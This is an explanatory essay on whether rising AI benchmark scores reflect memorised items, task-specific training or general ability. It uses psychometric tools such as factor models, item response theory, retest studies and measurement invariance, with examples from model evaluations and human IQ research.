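# When benchmark gains reflect task-specific training rather than transferable capability

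## What a rise in a benchmark score can mean

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks or questions, called items, with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, observes that AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were the same thing as capabilities. For example, a model that does well on a set of mathematics problems counts as good at mathematics. That inference is often sound, but it can fail because a score may rise for reasons that have little to do with how the model would perform on anything else. Psychologists and educational testers encountered the same problem long ago in people who practise for tests, and much of the vocabulary for it comes from them.

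In September 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of its new model, that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, against 78.5% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In this benchmark, a model must turn a known software vulnerability into a working attack. The vulnerabilities are in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and they were public before the test, so descriptions of them may have been in the training data. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), "contamination concerns" led the company to build a second set from 20 serious V8 vulnerabilities that came to light between June and August 2026. On that set, Sol scored 5.5% and Astra 39.0%.

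Both models did far worse on the newer vulnerabilities. Some of that drop presumably reflects remembered material, but it does not measure memory, since the newer vulnerabilities may be harder and the two scores may not count the same things. Astra still leads on the newer vulnerabilities, which neither model is likely to have seen, so memory cannot explain all of its lead. Astra may have improved at writing browser exploits in particular, through training on similar problems, or at technical problem-solving in general. The results on the newer set cannot show which, because exploiting new V8 vulnerabilities involves both skills.

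A benchmark score can rise because the model has memorized test items, has become better at the kind of task the benchmark tests, or has gained general ability that carries over to tasks nobody trained it on.

Models remember benchmark items because of contamination, which means that the items, or equivalents of them, were in the training data. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested for contamination directly by giving models only the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a widely used set of mathematics questions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, reproduced the rest of the problem word for word in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems correctly. The figures for Llama3.1-8B, a comparable model from Meta, were 3.8% and 2.4%. Qwen's completion rate fell to zero on a benchmark newer than the model.

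A model can gain task skill without any leak of test items. Fodor (2025), in *Line Goes Up?*, points out that a model can learn a benchmark's statistical regularities from example problems, and so score higher on items it has never seen without improving at general reasoning. The boundary between task skill and memory is not sharp. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, follow the mathematician Terence Tao in describing a spectrum. At one end a model reproduces a solution already in the literature, and towards the other it recombines known techniques in ways that can amount to legitimate research. *Learned or Memorized?* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from tests of code models.

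### What each stage of training contributes

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. Fine-tuning trains it further on a smaller set of chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and an automatic score for each attempt determines which behaviour the training strengthens. Any of these stages can produce every kind of benchmark gain.

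Pretraining seems to be the main source of general ability, but it can also raise scores in task-specific ways. *ZGCM-1* (2026) evaluated 54 saved versions of its model during pretraining, using fixed test settings, and found that every benchmark it tracked improved, though at different rates. However, Qwen was most likely exposed to the MATH-500 problems during pretraining. Many developers now also end pretraining with a phase called mid-training, in which they mix in more task-focused data that can teach the skills of particular tests.

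Fine-tuning is the most obvious way to give a model task skill. Fodor cites a study in which fine-tuning on the training portion of question-answering and reading datasets doubled performance on those datasets, while fine-tuning on some benchmarks lowered scores on others. Fine-tuning also leads the model to memorize test items if the training examples include them, and it may raise ability more widely if the examples are varied enough.

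Score gains from reinforcement learning are the hardest to interpret. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random, regardless of whether its answers were correct, and its MATH-500 score still rose. They then generated arithmetic problems that could not have been in any training data, and on those only correct rewards produced steady gains. They attribute the MATH-500 gain to contamination and argue that the random rewards made the model better at retrieving answers it had already memorized. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports this with evidence that the contaminated model became more certain of the answers during such training even as it became worse at predicting the text of the questions.

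That account now looks incomplete. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also used random rewards, training successive saved versions of the open model OLMo 2, and found gains on synthetic problems that the model could not have memorized. Versions from early in pretraining barely improved even with correct rewards. Later versions improved only with correct rewards. Once mid-training had begun, random rewards were sometimes enough, and one version rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. That figure is the best of 32 runs, so it shows what such training can achieve rather than its usual result. Still, random rewards contain no information, so they cannot have taught the model arithmetic. More plausibly, the model already had an ability from earlier training that it did not reliably use.

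The training stage that raises a benchmark score need not be the stage that produced the ability. *How2Everything* (2026) gives an example from a benchmark of how-to instructions. The researchers applied the same training recipe to versions of a model from different points in pretraining. Reinforcement learning added 3.56 points to the score of a version 10% of the way through pretraining and 20.33 points to the score of the finished one.

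### The gain equation

The sources become easier to keep apart with a small model from psychology. Suppose that a test-taker has a latent ability, one that nobody observes directly but that researchers infer from performance on many items. The one-factor model then gives

score on test j = intercept of j + loading of j × latent ability + error.

The loading is how strongly the test's score depends on the ability. The intercept is the test's score at a fixed reference level of the ability, here zero. The error covers everything accidental. Kearns gives the general form, with several latent abilities. Researchers dispute whether a single general factor describes language models, but one factor is enough to show the logic.

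Now write the equation twice, for an older model and a newer one, and subtract. If the loading is the same for both, then

gain on test j = loading of j × change in ability + change in intercept of j + change in error.

General ability enters through the first term and reaches every test in proportion to its loading. Training for one test changes that test's intercept, because the model now scores higher there than its general ability would predict. (That the loading stays the same is an assumption, which testers check with tests of measurement invariance.)

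In an example with no error, four benchmarks, A to D, have loadings on general ability of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. A new model's general ability is 10 points higher than its predecessor's. Its developer has also trained it on tasks like those in benchmark B, which adds 12 points to its score on B and nothing to its other scores.

| Benchmark | Loading | Gain from general ability | Gain from task training | Total gain |
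|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| B | 0.7 | 7 | 12 | 19 |
| C | 0.6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| D | 0.5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Someone who sees only a gain of 19 on benchmark B can't tell how much of it came from task training, because one equation can't determine two unknowns. The result fits a general gain of 10 plus 12 points from task training, a general gain of about 27 with no task training, or 19 points from task training with no general gain. Adding more items of the same kind would not help, since it would only reduce the error in the measured gain.

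Dividing the gain on each of the other three benchmarks by its loading gives 10 every time. A general gain of 10 would add 7 points to B, leaving 12 points that general ability does not explain. This calculation works only if the loadings are known and the developer did not train specifically for A, C or D. If task-specific training had instead added 8, 7, 6 and 5 points to the four benchmarks separately, the scores would be identical to those produced by a general gain of 10.

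Random error also limits what this estimate can show. If each score has an independent standard error of 2 points, the estimate of the unexplained part of the gain on B has a standard error of about 3.3 points. An excess of 12 points stands out clearly, but an excess of 3 could easily be chance. Many benchmarks are noisier than this. Three of the benchmarks in *ZGCM-1* had only 50 items each, so a single item moved the score by 2 points.

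Remembered items and task skill both raise the equation's intercept, so comparing benchmarks cannot separate them. Separating them requires fresh items of the same kind, like OpenAI's newer V8 vulnerabilities, or items that the developer never had. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, allows the second kind of check. OpenAI funded it and has access to part of it, while Epoch AI, the research group that runs it, holds the rest back. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that on Tier 4, the hardest part, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the 28 problems open to OpenAI and 55% of the 20 held back. Memory would produce the opposite pattern, but the difference was not statistically significant, and with so few problems the comparison could miss a moderate effect. It also could not reveal training on FrontierMath-like problems, which would help with both groups.

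An intercept can also move with no change in any model. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected errors that affected 42% of FrontierMath's problems. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that scores then rose across the board while the rankings stayed similar. Comparing scores from before and after the corrections would have shown a gain caused by the corrections rather than by better models.

Real gains are usually harder to interpret than the one in the example. OpenAI reports that Astra improves on Sol from 18.1% to 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional work, but only from 59.9% to 60.3% on LifeSciBench, a biology test. OpenAI also says it gave Astra "targeted training for professional environments". Task training would produce this unevenness, but so would a difference in the benchmarks' loadings, and two pairs of scores are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

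### Items, ability and the ceiling

The one-factor model treats scores as if they could rise forever. Item response theory (IRT) works with single items instead, and gives the probability of a correct answer. Its two-parameter form is

P = σ(a(θ − b)).

P is the probability that the test-taker answers the item correctly, and θ is the test-taker's latent ability. The item's difficulty, b, is the ability at which that probability is one half. The item's discrimination, a, is how sharply the probability rises as ability passes b. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number into a probability.

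Expanding a(θ − b) gives aθ − ab, so a corresponds to the loading and −ab to the intercept. Training on one kind of task makes those items easier for the trained model than for other models of equal ability, as if b had fallen only for that model. The formula no longer applies to a fully memorised item, because the model answers it correctly whatever its θ.

The curve also shows why equal gains in points need not mean equal gains in ability. With a = 1, a one-unit increase in θ raises P from 50% to 73% when ability starts level with the difficulty, but only from 95% to 98% when it starts three units above. Astra's score of 100% on ExploitBench is compatible with any sufficiently high ability, so the rise from 78.5% has no definite size on the θ scale. The rise from 5.5% to 39.0% on the newer items would be about 2.4 units if those items were all equally difficult and a = 1.

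### From a score to a claim

The underlying issue is construct validity, which is whether a test measures the construct it is meant to measure, such as mathematical reasoning. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) sets out several kinds of evidence for it. A test has face validity if it looks like a fair test of the construct, and content validity if its tasks cover all the important parts of the construct. It has convergent validity if its scores correlate with those of other tests of the same construct, and discriminant validity if they correlate less with those of tests of different constructs. Kearns gives the example of two mathematics benchmarks that agree with each other no better than either agrees with a geography quiz. There would then be little reason to speak of a mathematical ability rather than a general ability to do well on benchmarks. A test has criterion validity if its scores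 agree with some outcome outside the test.

Task-specific training can make a benchmark score a worse predictor of performance on other tasks, even if the questions stay the same. Fodor notes that this happens with IQ tests: people who practise or receive coaching on part of a test improve on that part, but the test then predicts their performance on other tasks less well.

Psychologists use the term transfer for the spread of an improvement to other tasks, and call it near transfer when those tasks are similar to the trained ones and far transfer when they are dissimilar. For a model trained on V8 exploits, a gain on exploits for another browser would be near transfer, and a gain in proving theorems would be far transfer. The distance is a matter of degree, which complicates the gain equation. Near transfer raises scores on several related benchmarks at once, and it will look like general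 ability if the comparison includes only those benchmarks.

The same FrontierMath score can support one claim about a model but not another. In early 2025, Fodor objected that problems requiring deep insight from humans might not require it from a language model. A preliminary analysis by Epoch AI gave this objection some support, finding that GPT-5.4 Pro had apparently solved one Tier 4 problem by using a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. But Astra has since scored 97.6% on Tier 4, and OpenAI reports that it also helped prove that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 186 apart, improving on the previous bound of 240. The proof is the kind of evidence from outside the benchmark that criterion validity requires, but it doesn't show that Astra can solve open problems on demand. When Adamczewski and Bloom gave Astra 68 open problems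 of the kind the mathematician Paul Erdős posed, with a budget of $300 for each, it resolved 3% of them, and the other four models resolved none.

How well a benchmark score reflects ability on other tasks matters most when a decision depends on the score. One such decision is whether a model has reached a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a developer's safety policy requires stronger safeguards or other action. OpenAI judged that Astra had reached such a threshold for cybersecurity, relying on expert-led attacks on a hardened browser and operating system as well as on benchmarks.

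A skill that comes from task-specific training is still real. Even if Astra's whole gain on the newer V8 vulnerabilities came from practice on similar ones, it would still write working exploits for V8 more often than Sol, and that may be all that matters to anyone responsible for Chrome's security. But the score would not support claims about other software or about technical ability in general, which would need their own tests.

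## Retest gains on human ability tests

In the late 1970s, the psychologists Anders Ericsson and William Chase recruited Steve Faloon, an undergraduate at Carnegie Mellon University, to practise repeating strings of random digits. An experimenter read out one digit per second. If Faloon recalled the whole string, the next one was a digit longer, and if he made a mistake, it was a digit shorter. Ericsson, Chase and Faloon reported in *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (1980) that his digit span, roughly the longest string he could repeat, rose from 7 to 79 over more than 230 hours of practice. He seems to have started with no special advantage, since Ericsson later wrote in Nautilus' *Not All Practice Makes Perfect* that Faloon was about as typical an undergraduate as they could have hoped to find.

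Faloon, a keen runner, learned to turn groups of digits into running times. The digits 3526, for example, could become 3 minutes 52.6 seconds, a fast time for a mile. He then had to remember a limited number of familiar times instead of dozens of unrelated digits. This coding is not enough by itself. In later experiments, even expert runners who stored a four-digit number as a running time could reliably retrieve only its first two digits. Chase and Ericsson proposed that skilled memory also depends on retrieval. In their theory, a trained person ties material in long-term memory to the current context and can then retrieve it quickly and directly.

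The skill did not carry over to letters. When the experimenters read out letters instead of digits, Faloon's span fell back to about six.

The strings were random, so Faloon cannot have memorized them in advance, and a tester who checked with new strings of digits would have found the same gain. The gain did not extend to letters, which he could not turn into running times. In terms of the gain equation, practice greatly raised the intercept of the digit test but did little or nothing for short-term memory in general. Digit span is also a subtest of the Wechsler intelligence tests, so an examiner who did not know about the practice could have taken Faloon's score as evidence of an extraordinary memory.

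### How much scores rise on a second attempt

*Retesting in selection* (Hausknecht, Halpert and colleagues, 2007) cites estimates that 25% to 50% of applicants in some organizational and educational settings take a cognitive ability test more than once. The paper pooled 50 studies, with 107 samples and 134,436 people, and found an average gain of 0.26 standard deviations, or about 4 points on an IQ scale with a standard deviation of 15. Coaching made the gain larger.

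Scharfen, Peters and Holling (2018), in *Retest effects in cognitive ability tests*, pooled 122 studies of up to four test sessions, covering 153,185 people. Scores stopped rising after the third session. Across the main meta-analyses, estimates of the gain between the first and second tests range from 0.23 to 0.42 standard deviations.

Part of the gain depends on whether people see the same questions again. Hausknecht and colleagues found larger gains when people retook an identical form of the test than when they took an alternate form, with different questions of the same kind. Scharfen and colleagues also found that the equivalence of the forms affected the size of the gain. Someone who retakes an identical form can remember particular answers, which is the human counterpart of contamination. If the alternate forms are equally difficult, the extra gain on identical forms roughly measures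 the effect of that memory. The gain on the alternate form must come from something else, such as familiarity with the type of question, better use of time or an increase in the ability itself.

*A general factor of intelligence fails to account for changes* (Estrada, Ferrer and colleagues, 2015) describes two studies that partly disagree about what people learn from taking a test such as Raven's matrices, in which they work out the missing piece of a visual pattern. Bors and Vigneau tested people three times and concluded that they had learned how to solve reasoning problems, but not by remembering particular items or changing their strategy. Hayes, Petrov and Sederberg tracked people's eye movements and attributed a substantial part of the differences in gains to better strategies. In both accounts, people seem to learn something that would help them solve a matrix they had never seen.

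Retest gains can be much larger than the averages suggest. Pallentin, Rummel and Danner (2026), in *Investigating retest effects in cognitive ability tests*, tested 203 people three times and found that scores rose by about 10 IQ points with each session. Memory tests showed the largest gains and creativity tests the smallest. People did not differ significantly in how fast their overall scores improved. If everyone improves by the same amount, the ranking of test-takers and the correlations between sessions stay the same, so a stable ranking is poor evidence that practice has not changed the scores.

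### Correlating gains with loadings

How the gains vary across subtests may indicate their source. If a person's general ability has risen, the gain should be larger on subtests that depend heavily on general ability. The psychologist Arthur Jensen based a simple check on this idea, called the method of correlated vectors (a vector is a list of numbers). Applied to retesting, the method has three steps.

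1. Give a set of subtests to a sample of people and estimate each subtest's loading on the general factor from the correlations among the subtests.
2. Test the people again and express the average gain on each subtest in standard deviations.
3. Correlate the list of gains with the list of loadings.

Suppose that four subtests have the loadings and gains below. The average loading is 0.65 and the average gain is 0.25.

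| Subtest | Loading | Loading minus average | Gain | Gain minus average | Product of differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.10 | −0.15 | −0.0225 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.0000 |
| C | 0.6 | −0.05 | 0.20 | −0.05 | 0.0025 |
| D | 0.5 | −0.15 | 0.45 | 0.20 | −0.0300 |

The products add up to −0.05. The squared differences add up to 0.05 for the loadings and 0.065 for the gains. The correlation is therefore −0.05/√(0.05 × 0.065), or about −0.88. People gained most on the subtests that depend least on general ability, so someone using the method would conclude that the gains were probably not in general ability.

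Jan te Nijenhuis, Annelies van Vianen and Henk van der Flier applied the method to 64 test-retest studies in *Score gains on g-loaded tests* (2007). According to Estrada and colleagues, the three researchers found a perfect negative correlation between score gains and g loadings, and concluded that the gains were specific to the tests and unrelated to general intelligence.

The correlation can't support a conclusion that strong. Michael Ashton and Kibeom Lee point out, in a paper that Dienekes (2005) quotes at length in *Method of correlated vectors demolished*, that other influences on the scores can hide a strong relationship with general ability. For example, if general ability rises by half a standard deviation, it adds 0.40, 0.35, 0.30 and 0.25 to the scores on the same four subtests, A, B, C and D. If familiarity with the questions adds another 0.05 to C and 0.15 to D, the total gains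 are 0.40, 0.35, 0.35 and 0.40. Their correlation with the loadings is then exactly zero, even though general ability produced 87% of the total gain.

The method can also wrongly indicate a gain in general ability. If coaching added 0.30 to A, 0.20 to B, 0.10 to C and nothing to D, the correlation would be +1 even though general ability had not changed. A correlation measures only how closely the gains fit a straight line when plotted against the loadings. If only general ability improved, the gains would be proportional to the loadings, so the line would also pass through the origin. The correlation also doesn't depend on the size of the gains. Ashton and Lee note that even a very high value is compatible with a weak relationship to general ability.

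Their other objection is that the loadings depend on which subtests are in the set. If most of them test vocabulary, the general factor will be largely verbal, and vocabulary tests will appear to have high loadings. Choosing different subtests could change the result even if nothing about the people tested changed.

The method of correlated vectors can mislead when researchers apply it to single questions instead of whole subtests. Wicherts (2017), in *Psychometric problems with the method of correlated vectors applied to item scores*, replaced one group's 60 matrix problems with 60 questions about anxiety and anger, or about personality. The method still indicated that the two groups differed in general intelligence, even though they had answered entirely different tests. Most of the dispute over the method concerns comparisons between ethnic groups, where researchers have used it to argue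 that differences in scores reflect general intelligence.

In *Analysing group differences in intelligence using the psychometric meta-analytic method*, te Nijenhuis and van den Hoek (2018) replied that Wicherts had attacked a strawman. They combine many studies rather than relying on single correlations, and they correct for five sources of distortion, including sampling error, unreliable estimates of the loadings and a restricted range of loadings. They also cite the many negative correlations in the literature as evidence that the method does not automatically produce positive results.

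The reply deals with some of the objections. Correlations based on a handful of subtests are very noisy, and pooling studies reduces the noise. But the examples above contain no noise. The zero correlation arises because two real causes of improvement offset each other, so pooling a thousand studies with the same pattern would still give zero. Even the perfect negative correlation in the 2007 meta-analysis could occur if general ability had risen a little and familiarity had added much more to the subtests with low loadings. The result is good evidence that general ability was not the main cause of the differences in gains between subtests, but it doesn't show that general ability stayed the same.

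### Latent change models

A latent change model uses each person's scores on every test to estimate how much latent ability changed. Kievit, Brandmaier and colleagues (2017), in *Developmental cognitive neuroscience using latent change score models*, give the standard form. Let θᵢ₁ and θᵢ₂ be the ability of person i on the first and second occasions. Then

θᵢ₂ = θᵢ₁ + Δᵢ,

where Δᵢ is the person's change in ability. That change may depend on the starting level:

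Δᵢ = α + βθᵢ₁ + ζᵢ.

Here α is a constant, β is the effect of the starting level, and ζᵢ is the rest of the individual's change. A positive β would mean that people who start higher improve more.

Nobody observes θ, so the model also needs an equation for the scores. With an intercept included, the score of person i on test j at occasion t is

Xᵢⱼₜ = τⱼₜ + λⱼₜθᵢₜ + εᵢⱼₜ,

where τ is the intercept, λ is the loading and ε is error. If each test's loading and intercept stay the same between occasions, the gain equation reduces, on average over people, to

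average gain on test j = λⱼ × average change in ability.

A single number, the average change in ability, now has to account for the gains on all the tests. With four tests there are four gains and one unknown, so the data can contradict the model. If it fits badly, at least one of its assumptions is wrong. Where the intercepts change as well, their term comes back:

average gain on test j = λⱼ × average change in ability + (τⱼ₂ − τⱼ₁).

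There are now five unknowns for four gains. To solve for them, the researcher has to assume that practice did not change at least one test's intercept. That assumption has to be based on knowledge of what people practised, because no statistical procedure can justify it by itself.

These models improve on the method of correlated vectors by requiring the gains to be proportional to the loadings, showing which test departs from that pattern, and comparing the departure with the random error in the data. Kievit and colleagues also let a test's errors on the two occasions correlate, so that a person's particular strength on one test is not mistaken for general ability. The models need several tests, because with only one test and two occasions, the simplest version fits any data perfectly and so cannot be rejected.

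Estrada and colleagues tested the assumption of stable intercepts. They gave 477 psychology students four intelligence tests and tested them again four weeks later. In between, 170 randomly chosen students completed 18 practice sessions on memory tasks, 114 completed 18 on tasks of speed and attention, and 193 did no practice. The researchers then fitted a series of models, each with stricter assumptions than the last.

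Estrada and colleagues could hold the loadings equal across groups and occasions without significantly worsening the model's fit. They could also hold the intercepts equal across the three groups at the second session, which means the practice sessions had added no detectable benefit beyond that of having taken the tests before. But when they held the intercepts equal over time and let only latent ability change, the fit became much worse. The chi-squared statistic, which rises as fit worsens, went from 95.6 to 207.9. They concluded that a change in general intelligence could not explain the gains.

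The table below shows each test's gain in average score divided by the test's loading, using their estimates from the model in which intercepts could change.

| Test | Loading | First score | Second score | Gain | Gain divided by loading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raven's matrices | 0.608 | 10.47 | 11.88 | 1.41 | 2.3 |
| Abstract reasoning | 0.927 | 12.04 | 12.25 | 0.21 | 0.2 |
| Verbal reasoning | 0.580 | 11.71 | 13.29 | 1.58 | 2.7 |
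| Spatial relations | 1.000 | 12.10 | 15.03 | 2.93 | 2.9 |

If only general ability had changed, all four values in the last column would be equal. Three are fairly close to each other, but the value for abstract reasoning is clearly different. The correlation between loadings and gains in this table is only 0.17, so the researchers would have learned very little from it about what had happened.

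The exception may also have arisen because the second session's questions were harder. Every student took the odd-numbered questions in the first session and the even-numbered ones in the second. This prevented them from remembering answers, but any difference in difficulty between the two halves would look like a change in the students. If the even-numbered abstract reasoning questions were harder, they would have reduced the gain equally in all three groups, which is the pattern in the data. Giving half of the students the even-numbered questions first would have settled this. The results count against a single change in ability as the full explanation, but they are weaker evidence about how much of the gain came from practice.

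The other three tests probably agree because familiarity raised scores on each to a similar extent, not because the students became more intelligent. The group that did nothing between sessions gained as much as the others, and four weeks of ordinary student life seems unlikely to raise general ability by that much. Tests of measurement invariance can check whether retest scores still measure the same thing as the original scores.

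### Whether practice helps with other tasks

Retesting studies mostly measure how much people gain from having taken a test before. Cognitive training studies test whether practice on one kind of task improves performance on another, which is closer to the problem of AI training. Much of this work concerns working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it.

Results are better for near transfer than for far transfer. According to Estrada and colleagues, a 2012 meta-analysis by Monica Melby-Lervåg and Charles Hulme found that short-term training might improve performance on tasks similar to the practised ones but not on dissimilar ones. A 2014 meta-analysis by Jacky Au and colleagues was more positive about training on the n-back task, in which people watch or listen to a sequence and indicate when an item matches the one a set number of steps earlier. Training raised scores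 on tests of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, by 0.24 standard deviations, or 3.6 IQ points.

This effect is almost the same size as the gain Hausknecht and colleagues found from retesting alone. A training study therefore needs a control group that also takes the test twice, and even a small problem with the comparison could produce an effect of this size. The studies in Au's meta-analysis had only 3 to 30 participants each, too few to use latent change models to examine what had improved.

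At least one larger study has had positive results. *Enhancing Cognitive Abilities with Comprehensive Training* describes an online trial that randomly assigned people to a varied program of cognitive exercises or to crossword puzzles. After 10 weeks, the training group had improved more than the crossword group on memory span, matrices, arithmetic reasoning and a test of inhibiting responses, and its gain on the overall measure was more than twice as large.

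Crosswords are a better control than doing nothing, since both groups spend time on a mental activity and may expect to benefit. But they don't give people practice with timed computer exercises, and some of the training exercises may have resembled the tests. The advantage on matrices is the most interesting result because matrices test reasoning, but it is a gain on only one reasoning test and could reflect something that helps with matrices in particular. Several of the researchers also worked for Lumos Labs, which sells the training.

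The COGITO study used much more practice. According to *Genetic associations with learning over 100 days of practice*, participants practised 12 tasks for about 100 days, with long sets of tests before and afterwards. The tasks covered working memory, long-term memory for events and perceptual speed. Estrada and colleagues report that an analysis of 204 adults in that study, using latent difference scores, found reliable gains in the underlying abilities. This conflicts with their own result, though the two studies differ in more than the amount of practice. A few sessions over three weeks may be too little to change an ability that 100 days of varied practice can improve.

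The evidence makes large far-transfer effects from short training unlikely, but does not rule out smaller effects from longer and more varied training. This matters for the comparison with AI because developers train models on much more varied material than any of these programs contained.

A gain that fails these tests can still be worth having. Estrada and colleagues quote the intelligence researcher James Flynn, who argued that a mismatch with the general factor "will not make the gains go away" if people really do perform better on cognitively complex tasks. They suggest everyday performance may be the best criterion for whether an ability has improved, but say solid evidence of that kind is still missing.

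### Checkpoints in place of test sessions

To study an AI model in a similar way, researchers would run a set of benchmarks on checkpoints (versions of the model saved during training) from before and after a particular stage of training. They would then examine whether one change in latent ability could explain all the gains.

Some parts of the design would be easier with models than with people. Answering a question does not change a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so a model learns nothing lasting from a test unless someone saves its answers and trains it on them. Researchers can therefore use the same questions both times, which avoids the problem with odd- and even-numbered questions, and can repeat the test many times to reduce random error.

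Control groups can be better too. Random assignment makes two groups of students similar on average, but researchers can start from two exact copies of a checkpoint. They could train copy T on tasks like those in one benchmark and give copy C the same amount of general training. Leaving out random error, the difference between their scores on benchmark j would be

λⱼ(θ_T − θ_C) + (τⱼ_T − τⱼ_C).

If T led only on the target benchmark, its training was probably narrow. If it led on every benchmark in proportion to the loadings, a difference in general ability would be the simpler explanation. But it is harder to identify benchmarks that the special training did not directly affect when the training set contains millions of examples and nobody has read them all.

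A model does not learn from being tested, but its developer can look at the benchmark score, change the training data and try again, which resembles coaching more than retesting. Fodor notes that psychologists recommend limiting how often one person takes a given test, and argues that the problem is probably worse for language models. Developers can adapt a model's architecture, training settings and data to a benchmark far more thoroughly than a person can prepare for an IQ test. Test questions may also enter the training data between two checkpoints, in which case using identical questions is no longer an advantage.

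An adult's general ability probably changes little in four weeks, so researchers have good reason to suspect practice when scores rise. They can't assume the same of a model, whose general ability may change a great deal between two checkpoints, particularly during pretraining, and increasing that ability is often the purpose of the training. Model scores can also change by far more than a fraction of a standard deviation, as in the random-reward experiments by Mao and colleagues. An item response model would then suit the changes better than a linear equation.

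The most serious difficulty is the small number of test-takers. Estrada and colleagues could estimate the loadings from differences in ability among 477 people, but two checkpoints of one model don't provide comparable variation. Intermediate checkpoints help less than they seem to, because each one differs little from the one before. Repeating the training with different random seeds would show how much the results vary by chance, but the models might be too similar to reveal how the benchmarks depend on general ability. Researchers could instead estimate the loadings from many unrelated models, if they assumed that the same loadings apply to the model they are studying. Those loadings would still depend on the choice of benchmarks, as Ashton and Lee found for subtests. A set of mostly coding benchmarks would produce a general factor that largely reflected coding ability.

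Researchers have already carried out parts of this design. The many checkpoints of *ZGCM-1* provide repeated measurements. Experiments in *How2Everything* and by Mao and colleagues show how the gain depends on the model's starting point, which is the relationship β describes in a latent change model. A fuller version would combine these features and add a control copy and benchmarks that the training did not target.

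Few developers publish the checkpoints required for such a study. Outside researchers can usually compare only finished models, which may differ in size, data and every stage of training, so they cannot attribute a gain to one stage. Developers could run the comparison themselves using their own intermediate checkpoints, but they would have to train the control copy.

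## Measurement invariance: does the test still measure the same thing?

A latent change model can turn score gains into a gain in ability only if the tests work the same way on both occasions. The same condition applies when researchers compare two groups, such as applicants who have and have not sat a test before, or two sets of models with different training. Psychologists call this condition measurement invariance. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, give the definition that William Meredith published in 1993. A score X is invariant with respect to group g if

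F(X | θ = y, g) = F(X | θ = y)

for every group g and every level of ability y, where F is the distribution of scores. In other words, once a tester knows someone's ability, knowing which group they belong to doesn't help to predict their score.

Measurement invariance requires that people of equal ability have the same chance of each score, whichever group they are in. One group can still score far higher on average if its members are more able. Task-specific training breaks invariance when a model trained for a benchmark scores higher on it than a model of equal general ability without that training.

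### Four levels of invariance

Researchers can't observe θ, so they can't pick out test-takers of equal ability and compare their scores. Instead, they fit the factor model to both groups together and hold more and more of its parameters equal across the groups. The usual sequence has four levels, and each keeps the constraints of the one before.

| Level | What researchers hold equal across groups | What they can then compare |
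|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which tests depend on which latent abilities | Only the overall structure |
| Metric | The loadings as well | How much ability varies and how it relates to other things |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Average ability |
| Strict | The error variances as well | Average ability and the spread of raw scores |

At each level, researchers compare the model's fit with and without the new constraints. Constraints can never improve the fit, so researchers test whether the constraints worsen it by more than chance would explain. If the constraints are true, the rise in chi-squared follows a known distribution that depends on how many free parameters they remove.

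Suppose researchers give four tests of one ability to two groups. The metric level removes three parameters, because one of the four loadings only sets the scale of θ. The scalar level also removes three, because it equates four intercepts but adds one parameter for the difference in the groups' average ability. At either level, chi-squared would rise by more than 7.8 only 5% of the time if the equality constraints hold.

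With thousands of test-takers, even trivial differences exceed that limit. Researchers therefore also look at the comparative fit index, which normally lies between 0 and 1, and many treat a fall of more than 0.01 as a sign that invariance has failed. A study of only 25 people or 25 AI models, by contrast, could miss a large violation and appear to confirm invariance.

Comparing average scores requires invariance at the scalar level because any difference in intercepts adds to the difference that ability produces, as in the gain equation. In the earlier example, task training added 12 points to benchmark B's intercept but left its loading unchanged, so B would pass at the metric level and fail at the scalar level. An analyst who compared averages anyway would attribute those 12 points to ability.

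Metric invariance is enough for comparing correlations, because adding 12 points to every trained model's score doesn't change how those scores correlate with anything else. When Estrada and colleagues retested students, the loadings held between sessions but the intercepts did not. Training can break metric invariance too. If practice brings nearly everyone close to a perfect score, the score hardly depends on ability any more, and the loading falls.

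### Rising IQ scores across generations

Average IQ scores rose through much of the twentieth century. Psychologists call this the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who documented it in the 1980s. Armstrong and Woodley (2013) put the rise at about 0.3 points a year, which adds up to 15 points, or one standard deviation, in 50 years. The largest gains came on tests that use abstract patterns, such as Raven's matrices, even though psychologists once regarded these tests as free of cultural influence.

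If the tests were invariant across generations, the gains would reflect a rise in the latent abilities behind the scores. In *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?* (2004), Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues fitted factor models to earlier and later generations together for five intelligence tests. They found violations of invariance, so a rise in latent abilities could not by itself explain the higher scores. This kind of analysis can show that something else changed but can't identify what.

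Fox and Mitchum (2013) proposed an answer in *A Knowledge-Based Theory of Rising Scores on “Culture-Free” Tests*. In an easy matrix problem, the parts that belong together look alike, such as identical dots that increase in number from left to right. In a harder problem, the parts that belong together may look different, appear in different places, and share only a role. The rule might be that each kind of part appears exactly twice in every row. Fox and Mitchum suggested that later generations were better at looking for roles that are not visible in the parts themselves. If so, pass rates should have risen most on problems with dissimilar parts.

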